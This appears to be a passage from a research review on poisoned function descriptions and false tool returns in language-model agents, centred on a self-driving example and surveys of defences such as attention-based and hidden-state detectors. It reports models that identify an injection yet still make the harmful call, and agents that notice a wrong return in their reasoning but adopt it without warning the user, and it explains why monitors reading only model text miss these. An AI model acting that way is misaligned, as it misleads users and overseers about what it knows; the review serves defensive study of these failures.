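Newer models were not always more resistant. Anthropic's improved from one generation to the next, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in safety training is the most likely explanation. They also point out that their scenarios build on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. If so, a low attack success rate is partly due to familiarity, and an unfamiliar attack might succeed more often.

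The nine middle configurations had similar average rates, from 23.4 to 26.1 per cent, but some models varied more between them than others. Llama 4 Maverick's rates differed by up to 36.5 percentage points across the nine, while DeepSeek-R1's were identical. The smolagents framework stood out at 34.4 per cent. It presents functions to the model as Python code instead of entries in a structured list, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training based on structured lists carries over poorly to code. If so, the format in which functions are presented affects how cautiously a model acts as well as which function it chooses. However, they did not test this explanation by examining any model's internals.

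Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from making the harmful call. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely fell for the attacks, but in four of the ten cases where it did, it identified the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call. A monitor that reads only what the model writes about its situation would have seen signs of resistance in those four transcripts and missed the harmful calls.

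All of this concerns whether agents obey planted instructions, mostly to leak data, and not whether they believe false returns. Fable 5 might refuse every hostile instruction in a description and still accept "None" from a poisoned detector. The study also provides little evidence about the kind of selection FuncPoison depends on. Many of the study's attacks succeed when the agent misuses a legitimate function, whereas FuncPoison requires the agent to call the attacker's function for what looks like its proper purpose. Wang's experiments are closer to FuncPoison. In the exploratory test, all five models favoured the listing with more sales language, and there was no hostile instruction to refuse.

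### Tracing a call back to a description

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, tried to identify which description caused a bad call from the model's attention, the weights its attention heads give to each earlier token. Their system, MindGuard, looks for calls influenced too strongly by a function the agent did not call. Suppose a user asks for a new folder and the agent instead opens a file of private keys. If the model gave heavy weight to the description of some third function while writing that call, that description is a likely cause.

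MindGuard first divides the context into parts, such as the user's request and the description of each function. It discards tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, which language models tend to have. For each remaining part it squares the attention weights between that part and the call and adds them up, so that many tiny weights don't outweigh a few large ones. This total, *w*, represents the part's influence. The system then calculates a ratio for each function *s* that the agent did not call:

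ratio(*s*) = *w*(*s*) / [*w*(user's request) + *w*(function the agent called)]

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard raises an alarm and identifies *s* as the source. It calculates the ratio separately for the function's name and for its arguments, because a poisoned description may change an argument, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which function the agent calls.

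Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on small open models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families. They mainly measured average precision, which summarises how accurate a detector's alarms remain as it catches more attacks. Average precision was 94 to 99 per cent when the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned descriptions, and 81.6 to 98.1 per cent when a poisoned description was present but hadn't affected the call. MindGuard identified the right source for 95 to 100 per cent of the attacks it caught, and the check added less than a second.

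With Qwen3-8b, a low threshold caught every attack but also flagged 38.9 per cent of harmless calls made in a poisoned context. A high threshold caught 91.2 per cent of attacks and flagged 0.9 per cent of those harmless calls.

MindGuard needs the model's attention weights. These are available to the company that runs a model and to anyone using an open one, but not to most developers who pay for access over the internet. Wang and colleagues concede that "Attention is not strictly causal", so a high ratio suggests but doesn't prove that a description produced the call.

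A more basic problem in the driving case is that the ratio covers only functions the agent did not call. If a poisoned front detector leads the agent to call it, its influence goes into the denominator, where MindGuard treats it as legitimate. Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude such calls, arguing that ordinary permission systems would easily catch a malicious function when it runs. That seems reasonable for a function that tries to open private files, but a front detector already has permission to run, and the agent is supposed to call it.

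Later work suggests that attention is a useful signal but not sufficient on its own. In *RouteGuard*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned skills, files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They too found that attention moved towards the malicious text, and that larger shifts were associated with more harmful outputs. But some attacks were easier to detect in the hidden state, so their detector uses both. It scored 0.88 on F1 on the hardest part of their tests. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1.

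Hidden states are not a dependable source of warnings either. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three open models during ordinary use, then tested whether the classifiers could pick out wrong calls under attack. The score was the chance that a wrong call would be rated more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under tool poisoning, the classifiers scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A simpler measure, the model's average uncertainty over the tokens of the call, scored between 0.73 and 0.80. These differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that using hidden states improved on the simpler measure.

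In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Tool-Guard, a defence that doesn't need access to the model's internals. It checks each call before it runs. One check tests whether the call is a sensible next step for the user's task. The other tests whether the call's arguments come from the user's request or from values returned by earlier calls, which would catch an unfamiliar account number. Neither check takes the functions' descriptions as input, so a poisoned description can't directly influence them.

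If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the function to a separate list rather than banning it, because it may be a legitimate function that another function's description steered the agent towards. The model then plans again, once with each list, so that the descriptions on one list can't influence the choice of functions on the other. In repeated tests on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 0.4 and 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. The checks alone, without the separate lists, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed far fewer of its tasks. With the full defence, the agent took about 3.7 times as long as it did unprotected, which would be a serious drawback in a moving car.

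The attacker in Tool-Guard, like the one in MindGuard, uses one function's description to make the agent call another function in a harmful way. In AgentDriver, a call to a poisoned front detector would probably pass both of Tool-Guard's checks, because looking for objects ahead is a sensible step in driving and the function takes no arguments that could look suspicious.

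## How a false return becomes the agent's conclusion, and why it looks genuine

Suppose an agent driving a car calls a poisoned front detector while a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The detector returns "None", and the agent concludes that the road is clear. This conclusion follows from what the detector returned, so someone who checks the agent's reasoning will find no error in it.

### From "None" to a clear road

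In AgentDriver, the model goes by the front detector's description and takes "None" to mean that the area ahead is empty.

The system then searches its memory for a similar past scene. In the system Mao and colleagues describe, the search first narrows the candidates by the car's motion, goal and recent path, none of which the detector affects. A language model then reads text descriptions of the remaining scenes and picks the closest match. Since the present scene appears to contain no pedestrian, the model will tend to pick a drive along an empty road, and the planner receives that drive's trajectory for reference. The match seems to confirm the detector's result even though it depends partly on that result.

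The model finds no objects to list as relevant. The traffic rules in memory are still correct, but the model doesn't apply a rule about giving way to pedestrians because it hasn't listed any. The planning step picks a manoeuvre such as moving forward at constant speed, and the model writes a trajectory through the pedestrian's actual position.

Mao and colleagues wanted AgentDriver to reason about things it can't see. In their example, a human driver sees a ball bounce into the road and guesses that a child may follow. A model that has received only "None" has no comparable observation to reason from.

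Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The agent's argument is valid but not sound, because its premise that "None" means an empty area is false for this detector. A reviewer who has only the agent's text can confirm that each step follows from the one before.

The agent's first step relies on an inference that can fail. According to its description, the detector returns "None" if no object is there. The agent infers the converse, that no object is there if the detector returns "None". But even an unpoisoned detector returns "None" when it misses a pedestrian. The agent makes the same inference whenever the road is in fact empty, and without it the agent could never use the detector to decide that it was safe to drive.

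A reviewer could catch some misreadings of "None". In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, the function that looks for a leading object checks only the car's own lane, up to 10 metres ahead, a distance a car covers in about 0.7 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. If a model took "None" from this function to mean that the whole road was clear, anyone who had read the function's description could point out the error. The agent with the poisoned detector does not misread "None" in this way, so a reviewer would not find this error in its reasoning.

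Long and Li mention the missing obstacle as an example of what a poisoned function can lead an agent to conclude, but they don't measure how often it happens. They measure how far the planned path is from a human driver's path, and how many planned paths hit something. Their attack success rate counts any scene in which the path strays too far or collides, so a failure to detect a pedestrian can count the same as a swerve with some other cause.

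They also argue that programs monitoring the agents' reasoning would raise no alarm, because only the input is false and every agent behaves normally. They have not demonstrated this, because none of the eight defences they tested checks the agents' reasoning.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, provide some evidence that agents can base conclusions on false returns, although the bad returns in their study came from simulated faults, not attackers. They gave agents running on four models tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made some of the function calls fail. In one example, the agent received only half the rows of a table, with no error message. It added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the full table came to $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning the agent accepts faulty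 data when it first arrives, without trying again or flagging a problem.

They then built a monitor that checks whether the figures in an agent's answer appear in the functions' outputs, and recalculates totals from the rows the agent received. Across all types of fault, the monitor cut the share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. For truncated data, the share fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The monitor's step-by-step supervision starts only after an error has appeared, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. An answer calculated from truncated rows also agrees with those rows, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that data is missing.

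### True and false returns can be identical

A false "None" is identical to a true one, so no filter that reads only the return can tell them apart. A filter that lets "None" through when the road is empty will also let it through when a pedestrian is ahead. Blocking every "None" would mean the agent could never learn from the detector that a road is clear.

Nothing else the model receives shows whether the return is genuine. Zhao and colleagues point out that in common MCP implementations, even the application around the model can't see a function's code. The format doesn't reveal a false "None" either, because the function's description lists "None" as a possible return. In AgentThink's library, every detector that searches a particular area returns "None" when it finds nothing.

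A failed call can be easier to recognise if something marks it as a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines calls that reach a function but return nothing usable. It finds that the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on whether the response's envelope, the part that reports how the call went, signals the failure. Models sometimes read missing data as zero or "none". In AgentDriver, "None" is already a normal answer, so if a broken detector also returned it, the model would read the failure as an ordinary report of an empty area.

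Kaynar and colleagues kept the function and the point of failure the same and changed only what the function returned. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2 per cent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent with a valid but empty result, and 16 per cent with an explicit refusal. The empty result is the closest of these to "None". It may have misled agents less often than partial data because the tasks implied that the data existed, so an empty result would look odd. "None" wouldn't look odd from a front detector, which often has good reason to return it.

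Researchers call an error silent if the output has the right format but the wrong content, and no error message comes with it. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues studied such errors by giving models a deliberately faulty calculator, and the models often accepted its wrong answers. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, uses the same definition and excludes mistakes in the agent's own planning or reasoning. It counts out-of-date values as silent errors, which would include a "None" that was true two seconds ago. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares several experiments of this kind and finds broad agreement that silent failures are the hardest to detect, though the figures can't be compared directly because the tasks and definitions differ.

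The return doesn't show where an error began, either. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of functions called ToolUniverse, argues for examining the whole chain between the agent and the underlying service, because the error doesn't always start in the function at the end of it. The model receives the same false "None" whether the cause is a dirty sensor, a detection network that missed the pedestrian, a program that passed on an old result, or an attacker.

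Detectors of indirect prompt injection look for instructions, and "None" contains no instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that such detectors' false alarm rates on harmless function outputs ranged from 0 to over 90 per cent. A detector with no false alarms would pass a false "None" as harmless. One that flagged nearly every output might stop it, but would be just as likely to stop an honest "None", so its alarm would give no information about the road.

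*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes that a model extract only the data the agent needs from each return, in the expected format. The method relies on hostile instructions not fitting that format. If a detector returned "None" with a command attached, the parser would probably remove the command and keep the "None".

Rules about permitted values have a similar limit, because a false value can still be a permitted one. A detector may return "None", for example, so a false "None" breaks no rule. The checks in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text.

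### Disinformation as a class of MCP attack

Zhao and colleagues' September 2025 classification has a separate category, disinformation, for functions that deliberately return false content so that the model or the user believes it and makes a bad decision. Among attacks that work through a function's output, it distinguishes disinformation from planted instructions, leaks of private data, phishing, and outputs large enough to overload the client.

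Zhao and colleagues give the example of an investment function that normally returns accurate analyses but at some point recommends a particular share to benefit the attacker. They think people would be more likely to believe this recommendation from a trusted model than from an unfamiliar website. In a car, the planner acts directly on what the function returns, so no passenger needs to believe it.

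The classification also covers resources, the files and other data that an MCP server makes available to an application. A malicious server can fetch the right data and then distort it, for instance by leaving something out. The missing pedestrian is a similar omission, although it comes from a function rather than a resource.

Zhao and colleagues built one malicious server to test output attacks and ran it 15 times on each of ten combinations of model and application. The attack succeeded in all 150 trials. They conclude that the applications add outputs to the context without filtering them and that the models pass malicious content on to users. The result covers output attacks as a class, so it doesn't establish a success rate for disinformation. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are several generations old.

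One proposed remedy is for applications to block coercive language and malicious files in what a server sends, but a false "None" contains neither. Another is to train models to treat server data with caution. This would apply to false statements, but caution alone would not help a model tell a false "None" from a true one.

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 31 attacks on MCP differently. In its "tool return attack", the returned text contains instructions for the model. False data is closer to its "hallucination attack", in which a function is described as providing live share prices but has no data source, and the user receives an invented figure. The label fits if the model makes up the figure, but not if it repeats one that the function returned. In that case, work on reducing hallucination may not address the problem.

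Guo and colleagues place this attack at the lowest of seven risk levels. That may be reasonable for a chatbot whose user can look up a share price elsewhere, but it would be hard to defend for a detector in a moving car.

Another experiment used a function that returned the same share price for every company. The experiment tested whether the function's description could make an agent alter files, and the constant price was only a convenience. A single call would look normal, but a user who asked about several companies would probably notice that something was wrong.

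### The probability of an obstacle after "clear"

An agent might try to protect itself by allowing for the chance that someone has poisoned the function. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this would help. It describes an ideal reasoner, not how AgentDriver's model works.

Suppose an obstacle is present in 20 per cent of scenes. An honest detector misses 2 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of empty scenes. The agent gives a 1 per cent chance that the function is poisoned and always returns "clear". Write *O* for an obstacle and *C* for a return of "clear". The probability of "clear" is then:

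P(*C* | *O*) = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0298

P(*C* | no *O*) = 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.9505

Bayes' theorem combines these with the 20 per cent starting probability:

P(*O* | *C*) = (0.2 × 0.0298) / (0.2 × 0.0298 + 0.8 × 0.9505) = 0.00596 / 0.76636 ≈ 0.0078

After the function returns "clear", the probability of an obstacle is 0.78 per cent. The probability would have been 0.52 per cent if the agent had been certain that the function was honest.

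Whether to brake depends on the costs. Let a needless stop cost 1 and a collision 100, and let a stop for a real obstacle cost nothing. If the probability of an obstacle is *p*, driving on costs 100*p* on average and braking costs 1 − *p*. Braking is cheaper when:

100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101 ≈ 0.0099

The threshold is 0.99 per cent. Since 0.78 is below it, the agent drives on.

The return also barely changes the agent's view of the function:

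P(poisoned | *C*) = (0.01 × 1) / 0.76636 ≈ 0.013

A "clear" result raises the agent's estimate of the probability that the function is poisoned from 1 to only 1.3 per cent, because an unpoisoned detector would also return "clear" in 76.4 per cent of scenes. Driving on is the right decision given what the agent knows. But if the function is poisoned, the agent drives on every time the function returns "clear", and an obstacle is present in one in five of those scenes.

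Greater suspicion alone wouldn't solve the problem. If the agent's initial suspicion were 1.9 per cent instead of 1, the probability of an obstacle after the function returned "clear" would pass the threshold and the agent would brake. It would also brake whenever the function reported an obstacle, so the car would never move, and the agent would be no better at telling which scenes were dangerous.

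*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that agents adopted plausible false search results 68 per cent of the time, but relying on a function is not a mistake in itself.

### What a second sensor adds, and what it costs

Suppose the car has another sensor, which misses 10 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of empty scenes. It is much less accurate than the honest detector, but its errors are independent of the detector's and the attacker can't alter its output. After the function returns "clear", this sensor reports an obstacle.

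The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of an obstacle divided by the probability of none. An alarm from this sensor is nine times as likely with an obstacle as without one (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by nine:

0.00596 / 0.7604 × 9 ≈ 0.0705

0.0705 / 1.0705 ≈ 0.066

The probability of an obstacle is now 6.6 per cent, well above the threshold, so the agent brakes. About 93 per cent of these stops are unnecessary. The disagreement raises the agent's suspicion of the function to only 3.2 per cent, because a false alarm from the weaker sensor is a more likely explanation. The agent can therefore avoid hitting the pedestrian without discovering the deception.

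The table gives the expected results over 10,000 scenes, 2,000 of them with an obstacle. When it uses both sources, the agent brakes if either reports an obstacle.

| Source of information | Collisions | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Honest detector alone | 40 | 400 |
| Honest detector and second sensor | 4 | 1,160 |
| Poisoned detector alone | 2,000 | 0 |
| Poisoned detector and second sensor | 200 | 800 |
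| None (the car always brakes) | 0 | 8,000 |

When the detector has not been poisoned, the second sensor nearly triples the needless stops. It is still worth having at the costs assumed here, because it saves 3,600 by preventing 36 collisions, while the 760 extra stops cost 760. The second sensor prevents 1,800 collisions when the detector is poisoned.

These gains depend on the sensors making their errors independently. In AgentDriver, the map of occupied ground could serve as a second source, but Mao and colleagues took the detection and occupancy networks from the same earlier driving system, so both might miss the same pedestrian in the rain. The map would be more useful against an attacker who had altered only the detection function.

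### What a record of returns can reveal

A single "clear" can't expose the function, but a long run of them might. If the scenes are independent, the probability that the function is poisoned after *n* returns of "clear" in a row is:

P(poisoned | *n* times "clear") = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.764ⁿ)

This comes to 13 per cent after ten returns, 69 per cent after twenty and 97 per cent after thirty. On a real drive the scenes wouldn't be independent, because an empty road tends to stay empty for a while, so thirty returns from one quiet street would be much weaker evidence than thirty from different places.

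Keeping count also causes needless stops. With these numbers, the agent would start braking at the fourth "clear" in a row, and an unpoisoned detector would return four in a row about a third of the time. The count would be more useful as a reason to inspect the function than as a reason to brake.

It also works only against a function that always returns "clear". A single report of an obstacle would rule out such a function, but not one that is usually accurate, like the investment function in Zhao and colleagues' example. A long record of good results might even make that kind of function seem more trustworthy.

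Comparing returns with what was actually on the road is far more informative. An unpoisoned detector returns "clear" for only 2 per cent of obstacles, while the poisoned one returns it for all of them. One confirmed miss would therefore raise the agent's estimated probability of poisoning from 1 to 34 per cent, and a second, in an unrelated scene, would raise it to 96 per cent. A function that gave false returns only occasionally would take longer to find, but each confirmed miss would still be evidence of poisoning.

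AgentDriver already keeps part of the record this requires. Mao and colleagues log every message from the function library, the memory and the reasoning steps so that people can trace how the system reached a decision. After a collision, investigators could trace the planned path back to the detector's "None". To show that the "None" was false, they would need a record of the pedestrian, such as the camera footage.

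## How often agents accept false returns

A driving agent whose only information about the road is a detector's "None" can't tell whether a pedestrian is ahead. But many agents could detect a false return because they already know the answer they are searching for, can do the calculation themselves, or have a contradictory return from another function. An agent that accepts a false return in these cases defers to the function despite having contrary evidence or an easy way to get it.

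An agent with no evidence against a false return needs another source of information, whereas one that sets such evidence aside might do better with different instructions or training. Several experiments in 2026 bear on both situations. The researchers altered what working functions returned, or made the functions fail, but did not plant anything in a function library, so their results don't show whether an attacker could get a false return to the agent. However, the model receives the same text whoever altered the return.

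### Fourteen models and three functions

In the broadest of these experiments, from September 2026, Yang and colleagues gave 14 models false returns from a web search, a sub-agent (another language model that reports on a document) and a code executor (which runs programs the agent writes).

In the search test, agents wrote their own search queries to answer 418 factual questions. Before the agents saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a false answer and removed the true one. Some false answers were plausible, such as the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz in place of the current one. Others were invented names, impossible numbers, or answers to unrelated questions, such as "11".

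In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise papers and novels from a set of 45. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each, never the text itself. In one version, Yang and colleagues replaced a main claim with a false one. For the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, the false claim was that the Transformer relies on convolution instead of attention. In another version, they kept all the true claims and added a false one.

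The third test used 300 arithmetic problems. If the agent's program printed a number *o*, the executor returned *o*′ instead:

*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r*ᵈ, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

*d* (1 or −1) made the number larger or smaller, and *s* (also 1 or −1) kept or reversed its sign. *p* was between 1 and 100 for plausible errors, with about half the values below 10, and between 101 and 10,000 for large errors. The factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so an agent that ran its program again got the same wrong number.

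The adoption rate is how often an agent that received the false content used it in its final answer. The override rate is the same measure, limited to items the model had answered correctly without the function in at least two of three attempts. The figures are averages over the 14 models.

| Function | Correct without it | Plausible falsehoods adopted | Override rate | Other falsehoods adopted |
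|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

Another language model judged the search and sub-agent answers. It agreed with human judges on 98.5 per cent of a sample of search answers and 94.4 per cent of the summaries on which most of the judges agreed. The override rate for the sub-agent is the least certain figure in the table because it depends on only 45 documents. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 14.9 to 40.7 per cent.

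Agents adopted an unrelated search answer far less often than an invented one, presumably because an invented name at least looks like an answer to a question about a person. A detector's false "None" is also an answer the agent could reasonably expect.

Adoption rates also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1 per cent of plausible search answers and GPT-5.4-nano 83.4 per cent. With the code executor, rates ranged from 4.9 per cent for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. But Muse adopted 67.7 per cent of plausible search answers, so a model's adoption rate with one function is a poor guide to its rate with another.

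Larger commercial models did somewhat better on search. On a subset of 90 questions, the share of plausible false answers that each model adopted after receiving them was 52.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, 59.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9 per cent for Grok 4.6. Their override rates were between 33.3 and 40.0 per cent. Each model answered each question only once, and Sonnet 5 received the false answer on only 60 per cent of them, so the confidence interval for its override rate runs from 13.6 to 54.5 per cent. The test is too imprecise to rank the four models, but it shows that larger models also adopt false answers.

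Errors also accumulated when a task needed two functions. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and use that number in a calculation. With correct returns, the agents answered more than 98 per cent correctly. When both functions returned false results, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent with search and 26.2 per cent with the sub-agent.

### Correct answers that agents gave up

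The adoption rate can't show whether an agent had contrary evidence, because the model couldn't answer many of the questions alone. The override rate comes closer because it shows that the model could produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model had good reason to trust that answer over the function's.

With honest functions, deferring is usually the right policy. Six of the models averaged about 53 per cent on the search questions from memory and 94.2 per cent with honest search results. If the errors of memory and search were independent, then whenever exactly one of them was right, the odds would favour search by about 15 to 1:

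(0.942 × 0.473) / (0.058 × 0.527) ≈ 14.6

Trusting search results over memory works well most of the time. But a model isn't told when its memory is right and the results are false, so this policy will sometimes lead it to replace a correct answer with a false one.

Agents deferred to search almost as often on facts that never change as on fast-changing ones, with override rates of 53.9 and 56.1 per cent. This suggests that their main reason for deferring was not that search is more up to date, even though they knew the date and a chancellor, for example, may have left office since the model's training. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

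In the arithmetic test, the agent could check the return for itself. Agents gave up a correct answer in 50.9 per cent of cases when the false number had the right sign, but in 15.5 per cent when the sign was wrong. The override rate was 13.0 per cent for addition and 57.7 per cent for logarithms. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted no false results in addition or division, but adopted 32 per cent of them in exponentiation. Agents evidently compare returns with what they can easily work out, and rely on the function when checking takes more effort.

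The highest override rate in the study, 91.9 per cent, comes from multiple-choice questions about long texts that the agent couldn't read, where a sub-agent gave it a false report. A model guessing independently among the four options would be right at least twice in three attempts about 16 per cent of the time. Some of the correct answers that agents gave up were therefore probably lucky guesses, which makes the high rate less alarming.

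*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied an agent whose function was a trained neural network, like the detector in a car. The network assigned each paper in a citation graph to one of 40 subjects. Nobody had tampered with it, but it made ordinary mistakes. The agent, running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the network 97.6 to 99.2 per cent of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter version agreed with it only about 60 per cent of the time, so the more capable model was also more deferential.

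The agent did worse without the network, although Wang and Vemuri describe its reliance on the network as blind deference. Among papers that mostly shared a subject with their neighbours in the graph, the network was right 71 per cent of the time and the unaided agent 42 per cent. A different function that looked up the neighbours' subjects reached 81 per cent, but only a separate version of the agent was given it, so the deferential agent was not ignoring a better source it had.

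The network could also return an anomaly score, a warning meant to flag papers it had probably got wrong. The agent could make up to six calls, but on 83 per cent of papers it made exactly one and never requested the score. It was instructed to consult the functions, which may explain why it called the network at all, but not why it stopped after the first answer.

### The same false number from a user

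Yang and colleagues tested whether agents give special weight to functions. They presented the same kind of false content to six models either from a function call, from the user in the prompt, or as background text under a heading.

The models were no more likely to accept false search results when they came from a function call. They adopted 75.4 per cent of plausible false answers from their own searches, 77.4 per cent when the user supplied the search results and 82.7 per cent when the results appeared as background. They adopted the sub-agent's false summaries at rates between 36.7 and 39.0 per cent in all three conditions.

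The results were very different for arithmetic, where the models adopted 40.2 per cent of wrong calculations from the code executor but only 1.8 per cent of those supplied by the user. On problems they could solve without help, the rates were 39.4 and 0.2 per cent. The models could reject nearly all the wrong numbers when the user supplied them, so inability can't explain why they accepted so many from the executor.

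A function's authority may not account for the whole gap, because more than the source of the number changed. The system prompt for the code executor instructed the model to use the tool to solve the problem, while the prompt for search only described the function as available. A model following its instructions might report the executor's number even if it doubted the number. The agent had also written the program and could check that it was correct, which is normally a good reason to trust the output. A bare number from a user has no such support. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions differed in access to the function and in the structure of the exchange.

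The contrast with search may arise because a model can check a doubtful sum by doing the calculation itself, but can only compare a doubtful news report with its memory. If so, an agent that can't see the road would probably accept a false "None" about as often from a function as from a passenger.

### Noticing a conflict and answering anyway

Some agents wrote that a return looked wrong before they adopted it. Among the models Yang and colleagues tested, two reasoning versions of Qwen3 make their full reasoning available. The larger one adopted a plausible wrong number from the executor in 173 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of those runs and included the correct value in 111, but it warned the user in only 12. The smaller one adopted such a number in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of them and included the correct value in 259, but it never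 warned the user.

These counts cover only runs in which the agent adopted the false number. They exclude agents that noticed a conflict and rejected the number, so they are not evidence that noticing a conflict is useless. The larger model adopted 19.2 per cent of the plausible wrong numbers, compared with 37.9 per cent for the version without extended reasoning. "Conflict" was a broad label that included remarks about rounding and formatting, and a mention of the correct value counted whether or not the model endorsed it.

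Other companies' models are harder to assess because they provide at most summaries of their reasoning, and often nothing. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1 per cent of adopted calculations. The model may have detected few conflicts, or the summaries may have left them out.

Most models called the code executor more often when it returned wrong numbers than when it returned correct ones, which suggests that they had detected something odd. Repeating the calculation couldn't help, because the executor applied the same factor every time. An agent could have exposed the fault by running a sum with an obvious answer, such as 2 + 2.

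Agents seldom told users about any problems they noticed. Across search and code execution, 4.2 per cent of the answers containing adopted falsehoods warned the user that the function might be unreliable. Muse gave two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5 per cent. Another agent that reads only the final answer would usually see nothing to distinguish an adopted falsehood from any other result.

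The contrary evidence can also come from a second function. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other. In one pair, the agent must prepare a briefing from an approved policy document. In the version it should decline, the file's own data gives the year as 2024, but the official register gives 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

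Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem that Liu and colleagues tested. On average, 17 models handled 28 per cent of these pairs correctly, from 15.4 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 40.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models mostly failed by going ahead when they should have stopped. In some tasks, the problem came to light only during the work. These included function failures and unexpected risks as well as conflicting evidence. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the crucial information from a function and carried on regardless.

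This result limits how much a second sensor could help in an agent-driven car. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent would brake if either source reported an obstacle. If one function returns "None" and another reports a pedestrian, the agent has the evidence it needs to brake, but it may not do so unless the system enforces that rule.

### What probes on arithmetic can detect

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of false returns inside three open models. They recorded each model's hidden state just after the code executor returned a number and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true returns from false ones. They included only runs in which the model then accepted the number. The probes scored 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000 on the scale that Bhandari and Lingthep used, where guessing scores 0.5.

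The hidden states therefore contained nearly all the information needed to tell the two apart, even when the answer didn't reflect it. This doesn't show that the models knew the numbers were wrong. Yang and colleagues trained the probes on labelled examples, and a probe can pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use. The pattern may even have been superficial. For example, the sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three decimal places, while multiplying that sum by an arbitrary factor usually produces more. Yang and colleagues report no control for such differences.

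The results are also specific to arithmetic, where the model's context contains everything needed to check a return. For example, a model that has read "12 × 12" and "158" has enough information to find the error. With a road sensor reading, the fact that would expose an error is outside the model's context.

The hidden state *h* is a function of the context *c*:

*h* = *g*(*c*)

A false "None" is identical to a true one, so if the rest of the context is also the same, *c* is the same in both cases, and so is *h*. Any probe, however well trained, will then rate both equally suspicious and do no better than guessing at telling them apart.

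The contexts would differ if something else in them depended on the pedestrian. If a model also received the camera image, as the original AgentThink did, or a report from another sensor, its hidden state might reflect the mismatch between that evidence and the return. Yang and colleagues did not test probes on search results or sensor readings, so their near-perfect scores show only what is possible when the context contains contrary evidence.

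### Honest, absent and misleading evidence

If an agent fell back on what it already knew, a false return could leave it no worse off than having no function at all. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by keeping the agent, its instructions and its available actions fixed and varying only whether the function returned honest evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence.

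Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The HotpotQA score, out of 100, measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. For the other two tasks in the table, checking factual claims and solving word problems with a calculator, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Honest | None | Misleading |
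|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Honest search results raised GPT-4o's score by 13.1 points compared with no evidence, and misleading results lowered it by 49.9 points. A developer who measured only the gain would greatly overestimate the search function's value if it might return false results. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and it answered only 100 questions.

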